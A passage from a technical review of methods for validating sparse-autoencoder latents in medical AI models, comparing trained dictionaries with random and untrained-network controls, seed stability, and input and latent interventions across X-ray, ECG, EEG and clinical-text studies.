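Average sensitivity fell with dictionary size, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is that a specific latent can activate in place of a general one. A latent for mathematics might not activate on algebra because another latent covers it. Similarly, a latent for pneumothorax might not activate on tension pneumothorax, the most dangerous kind.

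Tian and colleagues tested only fairly common latents, and only on text, so their percentages may not apply to medical images. But a hospital that took an inactive pneumothorax latent to mean that the model had detected no pneumothorax could be wrong for most patients who had one.

Low sensitivity also makes a name's poor score harder to interpret. In the MAIRA-2 study, the judge tended to predict too often that a latent was active. The team concluded that the names were too general, but the judge would make the same error if the names were right and the latents failed to activate on many of the cases that fit them.

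### When one model both names and judges

Skin folds on a chest X-ray can look like the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Suppose a latent responds to skin folds, and MedGemma misclassifies them as pneumothorax. MedGemma would then name the latent "pneumothorax". When it later classified new X-rays, it would repeat the error and assign that name to images with skin folds. Those assignments would match the latent's activity very well, so the wrong name would get a high score.

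Wesp and colleagues ran the naming and the judging as separate calls with different prompts, so that the judge could not recognize its own earlier answer. The model could still misread the images in the same way in both calls. A different model would be a better judge, though two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to validate the names in their study.

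Experts could also test a latent without naming it. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) had human judges pick out the one text that didn't activate a latent from among four that did. On 105 latents from a small language model, the judges succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the judges' scores. The judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, which is less of a concern for ordinary text than it would be for X-rays.

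A radiologist could do the same test with five X-rays. The result wouldn't depend on how well the latent was named. Success would show that the latent responds to something the radiologist can recognize, but not whether that something is the lung edge or the drain.

### The argument from agreement

The case for treating clinicians' annotations as the answer key rests on three premises:

1. Clinicians agree about what an image shows.
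2. If they don't mention a finding, it isn't there.
3. Anything important to the model is something that clinicians annotate.

**Clinicians disagree with one another.** Zafeiriou and colleagues report how well three pathologists agreed on prostate biopsy grades, using a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75–0.84 between pairs of pathologists, and 0.75–0.80 between the model and each pathologist on slides from the same scanner. When experts differ this much, a latent can disagree with one of them without being wrong. Comparing the latent with each expert separately is more informative than comparing it with one consensus label, because it shows whether the latent falls outside the range of expert opinion.

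**Radiology reports can omit findings.** A radiologist in an emergency department answers the referring doctor's question and may not list every old scar or catheter. Abdulaal and colleagues show an X-ray for which SAE-Rad correctly mentioned a dialysis catheter that the radiologist's report had omitted. An automatic comparison with the report would count that correct mention as an error.

Missing detail in clinicians' reports could greatly reduce agreement. *MedConcept* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on abdominal CT scans and named each latent with the closest term in a medical vocabulary. MedGemma then compared the 25 most active terms for each scan with the radiology report. The reports supported a median of 30–35% of the terms on one dataset and below 10% on another. The team suspects that the reports in the second dataset were less detailed. Wrong names would also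 produce low scores, and these figures can't separate the two explanations. Comparing each scan's terms with another patient's report would at least show how much agreement to expect by chance.

**Models can use evidence that nobody annotates.** Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named latents to zero before the grading network received them, which removed 98% of the network's pattern 3 calls and 90% of its pattern 5 calls, but only 49% of its pattern 4 calls. The remaining pattern 4 calls didn't depend on any latent named for that pattern. Some of the evidence for them may be a known structure that had too few outlines to get its own latents, and some may be things that pathologists don't describe at all. A latent that matches no annotation may represent one of these, or it may be noise.

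The failure of these premises weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones, because a latent without a matching label could still be real. But if a team chooses a latent using one group of patients and it tracks radiologists' labels for pneumothorax in another group, its activations almost certainly contain information about pneumothorax or something that accompanies it. Random labelling errors don't explain such a match, because they make it harder to achieve.

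Agreement with the pathologists' outlines is good evidence for the lowest of the five claims, that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. The Gleason study also has evidence of use, which comes from removing latents. As a control, the team removed 20 random sets of equally active, unnamed latents for each pattern, and none of these removals reduced the model's calls of that pattern by more than 15%.

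Even the weakest claim is about the model's activations, not specifically about the latent. A simple classifier trained on the raw embedding could also show that information about pneumothorax is present, and a few of MedCLIP's raw units were given good names without any SAE. Agreement supports the dictionary only if its latents match clinicians' labels better than the best of an equal number of random directions.

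## Do trained dictionaries beat random ones, and do they come out the same twice?

Researchers can run two tests of an SAE on a clinical model without knowing the model's true mechanism. The first is a null comparison, in which they replace part of the SAE, or of the underlying model, with random numbers and repeat the evaluation. If the score stays the same, it wasn't evidence that the replaced part had learned anything. The second is to train the same SAE again from a different random start and check whether the same latents appear.

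### What each control holds fixed

| Control | What is random | What can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The latents' directions | When each latent activates |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The directions' starting points, which they must stay close to | When each latent activates, and small changes in direction |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that decide which inputs activate each latent | The activation threshold and the latents' directions |
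| Random dictionary | The whole SAE | Nothing |
| SAE on an untrained network | The weights of the network under study | The whole SAE |

Suppose an SAE trained on a chest X-ray model has a convincing latent for chest drains. If a random dictionary has an equally good one, training the SAE added nothing. If an SAE trained on an untrained network also has one, the latent may reflect how drains look in the image rather than anything the model learned about diagnosis. An SAE could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

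### Frozen SAEs on a language model

Korznikov and colleagues, who also measured how many built-in directions SAEs recover from artificial data, compared trained SAEs with frozen ones on real language models. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. They scored three things besides reconstruction:

- **Interpretability.** GPT-4o-mini described a latent, then used the description to sort 50 texts that activated it from 50 that didn't.
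- **Sparse probing.** A simple classifier tried to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most relevant latent.
- **Causal editing.** The team copied some latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

The best frozen SAE scored lower than the fully trained one on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), but higher on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Guessing would score 0.5 on the first two tests.

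These pairs make the frozen SAEs look a little better than they were, because the best one differs from test to test. The full scores for one SAE design, BatchTopK, show that no single frozen version kept up on everything:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
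| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The team also ran 30 comparisons per test across two SAE designs, five frozen versions and three model layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the comparisons with no significant difference are weak evidence that the SAEs were equally good. It is more accurate to describe the frozen SAEs as slightly worse on most tests.

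The editing test was also nearly uninformative in two of the three layers. Its score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In those two layers the trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 and the frozen ones 0.48–0.52, so neither did much better than no edit at all.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. The criticism holds up, because an SAE with nearly random directions can reach an interpretability score of 0.87. If a team reported that score for a medical SAE without a control, readers couldn't tell whether the SAE had done better than a nearly random one.

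### What the unfrozen half can learn

A frozen SAE is only partly random, and the parts that still train could explain much of its success. The interpretability test depends on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines. In the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen versions, the encoder trains normally, so it can still learn to detect a real property of the text. In the frozen-encoder version it can't, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. We would expect this if much of the interpretability came from learned encoders.

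The soft-frozen decoder can also learn to align its directions partly with real features. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any starting point being that close to a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the SAE can't have found the features' exact directions. But a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with the feature is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, while the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1.

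When the team raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers that maximum from 0.6 to 0.31, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Partly learned directions therefore don't fully explain these scores. The team suspects that ordinary SAEs also rely heavily on their random starting points. In one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions had hardly moved.

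A larger dictionary also makes it more likely that some random direction will match a concept. A random direction in a trained model's activations can correlate with sentiment, and the best of 73,728 will correlate more strongly than most. This correlation holds up on new data, unlike a chance match in a small sample of patients, so splitting the data doesn't reveal that the match came from searching many directions. Only a comparison with a random dictionary of the same size does.

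The only image experiment was less systematic. The team looked at the pictures that activated trained and fully random SAEs on CLIP, a general-purpose model for images and text. Some trained latents were clearly more coherent than random ones in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the network rather than the SAE. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the input, and randomized the rest. They also used the models as they were before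 training.

A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and judged whether highlighted words in new examples matched the description. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed the information about which word it was.

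One explanation is that the sparse structure comes from the text. Most words and topics are absent from most sentences, so the input already looks like a sum of a few directions from a large stock, x = Dz. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the list z of what is present stays the same, and an SAE can recover it. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues ran small simulations which suggest that these steps can make the output look even sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

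Latents from randomized networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to describe.

An untrained network doesn't always do this well. The gap between trained and randomized networks was larger in the smallest Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike words, need not be sparse in the input. Medical images might resemble either text or chess in this respect. A random network could easily preserve a chest drain, which is a distinct object in a minority of X-rays, but might not preserve an enlarged heart, which is a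 matter of degree and depends on the proportions of the whole chest. Finding out for a given X-ray model requires randomizing its weights and repeating the entire analysis, including naming the features.

### Six ECG models against random dictionaries

*ECG-InterpBench* tests SAEs on medical data and includes a random control. It covers 450 SAEs trained on six ECG foundation models, at five depths in each model, with five dictionary sizes from 768 to 24,576 latents and three random seeds. The main dataset, PTB-XL, has 21,799 ECGs and 49 properties of the waveform, such as heart rate and the duration of the QRS complex (the spike produced when the heart's main pumping chambers activate).

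For each measurement, the team chose the latent that correlated most strongly with it in 4,096 training ECGs, then checked that latent's correlation with the measurement in ECGs from other patients. They did the same with the models' raw units and with 20 random dictionaries of 6,144 directions, which had the same limit on active latents. The table gives the average correlations, ignoring sign, for dictionaries of that size, and reconstruction scores averaged over all five sizes.

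| ECG model | Reconstruction | Best SAE latent | Best random direction | Best raw unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 | 0.265 | 0.231 | 0.325 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.421 |
| CSFM | 0.964 | 0.266 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 | 0.321 | 0.243 | 0.385 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 | 0.320 | 0.232 | 0.377 |
| ST-MEM | 0.916 | 0.311 | 0.245 | 0.379 |

In every model, the SAE latents correlated more strongly with cardiologists' measurements than the random directions did, by 0.034 to 0.088. The team chose both using training patients and from the same number of candidates, so selection doesn't explain the difference, and training the dictionaries did help. The random directions still reached correlations of 0.19–0.29, so most of each SAE latent's correlation was available without training the dictionary.

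The raw units did better than the SAE latents in all six models, even though there were only 768 of them. Sparsity may be the reason. Each ECG activated an average of 96 of the 6,144 latents, so a typical latent was zero on about 98% of ECGs. A latent that is zero for most patients can't closely track heart rate, which varies across all of them. The random dictionaries had the same limitation and the raw units did not, so the random dictionaries are a fairer comparison for the SAEs. The result might be different for findings that are either present or absent.

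Changing SAE latents did disturb estimates of unrelated measurements less than changing raw units in all five models that qualified for the comparison. The team changed five latents or five raw units at a time, sizing the changes so that both moved an estimate of the target measurement by the same amount. In CSFM, the side effects on unrelated estimates were 0.94 times the intended effect with latents and 2.13 times with raw units. These were estimates read from the activations, not diagnoses, and the comparison did not include random latents.

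HuBERT-ECG had the best reconstruction, but its latents matched worst in the table and had the smallest advantage over random directions. The SAE may not be the cause. A linear readout of all HuBERT-ECG's activations reached an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for ECG-FM, so there was less information about these measurements to find. ECG-JEPA had the best-matching latents. When the team repeated all 450 SAEs on MIMIC-IV-ECG, a hospital collection, with 100,000 ECGs and seven measurements, HuBERT-ECG again led in reconstruction and ECG-JEPA in matching.

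All six ECG models were already trained on ECGs, so these comparisons test the effect of training the dictionaries. They don't measure how many of the same latents an SAE would find in an untrained ECG model.

### Matching latents across training runs

Two SAEs number their latents arbitrarily, so latent 417 in one has no special connection to latent 417 in the other. Researchers first have to pair them up. A common way is to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity:

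agreement = (1/n) × max over pairings m of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bₘ₍ᵢ₎)|

Here aᵢ is the direction of latent i in the first SAE, and bₘ₍ᵢ₎ is the direction of its partner in the second. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible pairing.

Suppose each SAE has two latents, with these cosines:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both a₁ and a₂ are closest to b₁, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing a₁ with b₁ leaves a₂ with b₂, for an average of 0.50. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ raises the average to 0.825, so the algorithm uses the second pairing. Some researchers instead let several latents share a nearest neighbor, which gives nearly the same results in practice.

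Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared in SAEs with about 33,000 latents on a small Pythia model, and 30% in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine training runs to compare, about 35% of a Pythia SAE's latents appeared in no other run.

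Many unshared latents still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, although its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A plausible description therefore doesn't mean that a latent will reappear in another training run. The model may also represent a concept that one SAE has no latent for, since another run might have found it.

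### What comes back, and what doesn't

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10%, which were unstable, reappeared in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

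Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less often, and more of them responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomized GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, but many automatically generated descriptions still scored well. Repeated training could therefore help distinguish structure that a clinical model has learned from structure that is merely easy to describe.

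As a group, though, the unstable latents occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't pure noise. A subspace is the set of all directions made by combining a few given ones, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Suppose one SAE describes a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another uses the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Every latent's best cosine is only 0.71, but the two SAEs cover the same plane, so they have the same information and divide it up differently.

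Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this instability with artificial data in which 80 features had general directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, though they don't claim it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

### How stable were the ECG dictionaries?

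*ECG-InterpBench* measured stability by comparing the three seeds in pairs, using up to 256 of the most active latents from each SAE. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, stability across the six models was 0.29–0.38 for individual latents and 0.70–0.78 for subspaces.

The first number is the average cosine between matched latents, relative to random pairing. A cosine of 0.34 is an angle of about 70 degrees, so a typical latent had no close counterpart. The same average could also arise if a third of the latents matched almost perfectly and the others hardly at all. It is still above chance, since two sets of 256 random directions in 768 dimensions would average only about 0.1 after the best pairing. The true stability may be somewhat higher, because a latent whose counterpart ranked 300th in the other SAE could not be matched to it.

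The second number measures how much the subspaces spanned by the selected latents overlap, with 1 meaning they are identical. At 0.70–0.78 it looks much better than the first, but large subspaces overlap a good deal by chance. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would score 256/768 = 0.33 if the score is an average of squared cosines, or 0.58 if it is the square root of that average. *ECG-InterpBench* gives no chance level for this score, so the result could be strong or modest.

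A cardiologist who named the latents in one of these SAEs couldn't expect the names to fit an SAE trained with a different seed. A claim about a group of latents, such as "these directions together carry information about heart rate", is more likely to hold across seeds.

### The case for demanding consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as reconstruction. If latents change with the seed, nobody can replicate a circuit built from them, and people have to name them again after each training run. In medicine, specialists would have to do the naming.

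Song and colleagues argue that a dictionary is more useful if its parts are stable, though some researchers think it only has to be useful. They also argue that low stability isn't inevitable. TopK SAEs on a Pythia model reached an average agreement of 0.80, but the team chose each design's settings to maximize agreement, so this is closer to a best case than a typical one. Matched latents with higher cosines also had more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for the best-matched group and 1.7 for the worst-matched.

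They also give a theoretical reason to expect separate training runs to produce the same dictionary. If every input uses at most k latents, reconstruction is perfect and the data cover enough combinations of latents, only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its latents. The theorem they cite uses k × C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of latents and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For an ECG dictionary with 6,144 latents and 96 active, that is more than 10⁴²⁸ examples. Real SAEs can agree with far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

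Studies disagree about which SAE design is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the L1 SAEs also had worse reconstruction. The studies used different models and measures, so a hospital would have to measure the stability of its own SAE.

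Discarding every unstable latent would be risky in medicine. In Song and colleagues' experiment, latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average match of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active group. Latents for rare diseases are likely to be among the least stable, so discarding unstable latents would tend to remove those for the findings doctors are most likely to miss.

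### Which controls did the medical-text SAEs have?

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue for training medical SAEs only on medical text. They trained SAEs on two Gemma 2 models using 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with GemmaScope, a public set of SAEs trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance on medical text, and the descriptions of their latents scored better.

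The only comparison, with GemmaScope, supports the limited claim that training on medical text helps an SAE reconstruct medical text. It doesn't show that the latents are closer to the model's own features, because a frozen SAE trained on the same questions might also have beaten GemmaScope. Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAEs explained only a few points less variance than trained SAEs, and the descriptions of their latents scored nearly as well.

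The test text also favored the medical SAEs. The dataset contained about 50 million tokens. Training used 49 million of them, and scoring the descriptions also used 49 million, so the SAEs must have been trained on most of the scoring text. Medical notes from another source would be a fairer test.

High description scores don't separate the two kinds of SAE well either. Among the examples in the paper, the medical SAE had a latent for infectious mononucleosis with a perfect score, while GemmaScope had one for the word "often" at 0.98. The medical latents sound more useful, but one of them, at 0.97, is called "Lapse Feature" and responds to prolapse of both a heart valve and the uterus. It may just detect a string of letters, the kind of latent Heap and colleagues found in randomized networks.

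O'Neill and colleagues did not train with multiple seeds or compare their results against random dictionaries or untrained networks. They mention human evaluations and steering experiments as further support but give no results for them. The missing controls are a frozen-decoder SAE trained on the same text, an SAE trained on a randomized Gemma model, and two more seeds of the medical SAE. These would take little work compared with the original study.

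### Stable, better than chance and still wrong

Sparsity can lead an SAE to learn one latent for pneumothorax and chest drains together, and every seed may learn the same one. That latent would have a cosine similarity close to 1 between runs and would predict pneumothorax far better than any random direction, even though it doesn't separate the disease from its treatment. Repeated training can reveal errors that vary with the random initialization, but not this one, because the training objective rewards it.

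Low agreement between runs can come from a dictionary with more latents than it needs, as well as from one that has missed the features. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, the SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features. It recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77, because several latents could match the same feature and the matching latents differed between runs.

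## Do interventions show that the model uses what was found?

A latent can match radiologists' labels, outperform every random direction and reappear in each training run even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change either the input or the latent and observe the effect. These two experiments support different claims.

One way to intervene is to edit the input, for example by painting over the chest drain in an X-ray. If a latent becomes less active, it responds to something the painting changed. If the pneumothorax score also falls, the score depends on something the painting changed, but not necessarily on the latent, because the drain could affect the score by another route. Another way is to leave the X-ray alone and lower the latent's activation inside the model. If the score falls, the later layers use the latent's direction, but the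 result doesn't show whether that direction represents drains, tubes in general or something else.

| What researchers change | What they measure | What an effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The latent | The latent is sensitive to the edit |
| The input | The model's output | The output depends on something the edit changed |
| The latent | The model's output | Later layers use the latent's direction |

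Combining the experiments gives a stronger test. Suppose painting over the drain lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5. The researchers then run the model on the original X-ray, but set the latent to the value it had for the painted one. If the score falls to 0.8, the latent accounts for about a quarter of the drain's effect, and the rest reaches the score through other parts of the model.

### When a bigger edit looks like a better match

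The results of input edits can be misleading, which is easiest to see in electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. An EEG is a mixture of rhythms, and a filter can remove one frequency band and leave the others. Removing the alpha band (8–12 cycles per second, or Hz) may change an SAE's latents much more than removing another band does. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) tested whether such a difference shows that the SAE has found alpha.

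They used two EEG foundation models, CBraMod and REVE, and the image model DINOv3, which received each recording as a picture. They trained SAEs at three depths of each model on each of three datasets, which gave 27 configurations. The control edit removed an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. They compared the two edits using the ratio

R = (average of |f_alpha − f_clean|) / (average of |f_control − f_clean|)

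Here f is the fraction of the EEG's segments on which a latent is active, and both averages are over all latents. The absolute values are needed because these TopK SAEs have exactly 32 active latents per segment. If some latents become active more often, others must become active less often, so the signed changes would average to zero.

Removing alpha changed the latents more than removing the control band in all 27 configurations, and R averaged 7.33. But EEGs have much more power at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the recording 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as removing the control band did, depending on the dataset.

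Cao and colleagues therefore weakened the larger edit until the two were the same size. For a recording x and its filtered version x′, they measured the distortion

D = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖²

They took the smaller of the two distortions as the target, D*, and blended each filtered recording with the original:

matched recording = (1 − λ)x + λx′, where λ = √(D* / D)

The square root is needed because blending multiplies the difference between the recordings by λ, and so the squared difference by λ². Suppose removing alpha gives a distortion of 0.36 and removing the control band gives 0.01. The target is then 0.01, so the control edit stays at full strength. The alpha edit gets λ = √(0.01/0.36) = 1/6 and removes only a sixth of the alpha rhythm's amplitude.

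After matching, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, with a median of 1.24, and 19 of the 27 configurations remained above 1. The results varied a good deal between models and datasets. Averaged over the three depths, the matched ratios were:

| Model | Imagined movement | Imagined speech | Mental arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 1.12 | 2.10 | 1.02 |
| REVE | 1.62 | 2.36 | 1.46 |
| DINOv3 | 0.82 | 1.39 | 0.86 |

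Much of the remaining effect comes from the imagined-speech dataset, without which the average would be about 1.15. Resampling the test subjects gave an interval of 1.29 to 1.49 for the overall average, but the three test sets contained only 2, 4 and 15 people. Cao and colleagues say the interval shows how stable the average is across those people and doesn't extend to new ones.

Edits matched on distortion also differ in how much power they remove. In the example above, cutting the amplitude of alpha by a sixth leaves (5/6)² = 69% of its power, so the edit removes 31% of 0.36, or 0.11 of the recording's total power. The control edit removes only 0.01, so the alpha edit removes 11 times as much, which might explain some of the remaining difference. When the team divided the original responses by the power removed, the ratio was 0.28 and no configuration was above 1. Dividing by the change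 in the recording gave 1.32. We can't say how selective the latents are for alpha without first deciding what counts as an edit of equal size.

The paper maps each kind of evidence to the strongest claim it supports:

| Evidence | Strongest claim | Status in the EEG study |
|---|---|---|
| Latents change when alpha is removed | They are sensitive to this edit | Measured |
| They change more than under a control edit with equal distortion | They are more sensitive to this edit than to that control | Measured |
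| They change more than under many matched edits that remove other things | They respond specifically to alpha | Not established, because there was one control |
| They vary with alpha power in unedited recordings | They are associated with alpha power | Measured |

For the last row, the team picked latents that had responded selectively to alpha removal in a separate full-strength test. Most of these latents aren't simple alpha detectors, which would be more active when alpha is strong. Their average correlation with alpha power was −0.07, and the average was negative in 23 of the 27 configurations. They do carry some information about alpha, since their average correlation ignoring sign was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for equally active latents that hadn't been selected.

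The map does not show whether changing a latent changes a prediction, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about this. For an X-ray, their approach would compare the effect of painting over a drain with the effect of painting over several other structures, such as a stretch of rib or an ECG lead, keeping the total pixel change the same.

### The same problem inside the model

Edits to latents also need a matched control, because almost any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output. The simplest control is an edit in a random direction, scaled on every input to the same length as the edit to the named latent. Comparing the latent with 99 random directions tests whether it has a special role, because without one it would have the largest effect of the 100 only one time in 100.

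The model may barely use a random direction, so a stricter control is to intervene on other trained latents that are about as active as the named latent. The study of prostate cancer grading used this control.

### Removing latents from a medical-coding model

In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) trained SAEs on a language model that assigns medical codes to patients' notes, and removed latents by subtracting their contributions from the activations. They measured how much the probability of the most likely code fell and how much the probabilities of all the other codes changed in total. A precise edit should have a high ratio of the first to the second.

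The coding model already had an attention mechanism that highlights the words most relevant to each code. Wu and colleagues ran the test on the highlighted words alone and then on all words.

| What the edit removed | Fall in the top code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, highlighted words | 0.84 | 2.6 | 0.326 |
| Principal components, highlighted words | 0.83 | 2.6 | 0.318 |
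| The highlighted words entirely | 0.83 | 2.6 | 0.316 |
| Random encoder's directions, highlighted words | 0.85 | 387.9 | 0.002 |
| SAE latents, all words | 0.88 | 183.5 | 0.005 |
| Random encoder's directions, all words | 0.97 | 256.1 | 0.003 |

The random encoder lowered the top code as much as the SAE did, so that drop alone is not evidence for the latents. The random encoder also disturbed the other codes about 150 times as much, but the SAE's apparent advantage may come from differences in the size of the edits, which the results don't include. A random encoder that subtracted far more from the activations would cause this kind of disturbance whatever its directions were.

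The other rows are less flattering to the SAE. Removing its latents was barely more precise than deleting the highlighted words outright. When the team removed latents from all words, the ratio fell from 0.326 to 0.005. Most of the precision therefore came from the attention mechanism's choice of words. (A second SAE design, SPINE, did better on all words, with a ratio of 0.061.)

In a steering test, the team gave the model blank text, set one latent at a time to 50, and counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. SPINE could switch on 3,681 codes this way, and so could the random encoder. The encoders differed when the team used the codes each latent switched on to work out why the model had highlighted words such as "and". SPINE's latents led to the right code 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the other SAE's and 26% for the random encoder's. Latents could often change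 an output without doing so in a way that matched their behavior on real notes.

### Suppressing formatting in clinical notes

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, looked for latents that a model's predictions shouldn't depend on. Their models use intensive care discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. The notes contain line breaks, section markers and placeholders for removed names, which may correlate with death without reflecting the patient's condition. Google's Gemini labelled each latent three times, and the team suppressed a latent only if all three labels described it as a formatting or de-identification artifact unrelated to mortality. They then trained the later layers with those latents suppressed.

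In ClinicalBERT, the best-known model tested, suppression near the top of the network raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.858. The AUC improved significantly in four of the eight combinations of model, layer and SAE design. F1 improved significantly in five when the team classed every patient with a predicted risk above 0.5 as likely to die, but in none when they chose the best threshold for each model on separate data. Suppression seems to have helped mainly by improving the calibration of the predicted risks, and less by helping the model distinguish patients who died from those who survived.

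Blocking artifact latents improved predictions, while the control, blocking the same number of mortality-related latents, made them worse. Mu and Chen take this as evidence against a general benefit from blocking latents, but it doesn't quite rule one out. Blocking any set might help a little by making the model simpler, and blocking mortality-related latents would still hurt overall because the model needs them. The experiment didn't block a random set of latents, which would have helped separate these explanations. The two edits may also differ in size despite the equal number of latents, since some latents are much more active than others.

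The study includes a rare direct comparison between editing the input and editing latents. Deleting the artifacts from the text before training gave ClinicalBERT an AUC of 0.855, almost the same as the 0.858 from suppressing latents. Results for the other configurations were mixed. When an artifact is visible in the text, deleting it tests whether the model needs it without relying on someone's interpretation of a latent.

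To audit individual predictions, Mu and Chen estimate the effect of removing each latent by multiplying its activation by the slope of the risk score in the latent's direction. On 30 notes, these estimates ranked latents in almost the same order as actual removal did (rank correlation 0.98), but the estimated effect sizes had an average relative error of 0.38. The estimates are therefore a good way to choose which latents to actually remove, but they have all the problems of removal itself.

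### Steering models that write radiology reports

Steering a report-writing model helps with validation because the report also shows what else changed. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* describes such a test on MAIRA-2. The team added a latent's direction to the activations at every word, generated new reports for 7,906 studies, and had a language model score both the changes that fitted the latent's name and those that didn't.

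Even for the most successful latent, just 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. Raising a latent for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) produced both intended and unintended changes in 27.4% of reports. About 35% of reports didn't change. Some latents produced almost no intended changes but altered more than half of the reports in other ways. Raising a latent named for notifying doctors by telephone added a collapsed lung and a second pleural effusion to one report.

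The main results don't include a control that steers MAIRA-2 in a random direction at the same strength, so we don't know how often that would also make it mention an effusion. The rate might be well above zero, because effusions are common in chest X-ray reports.

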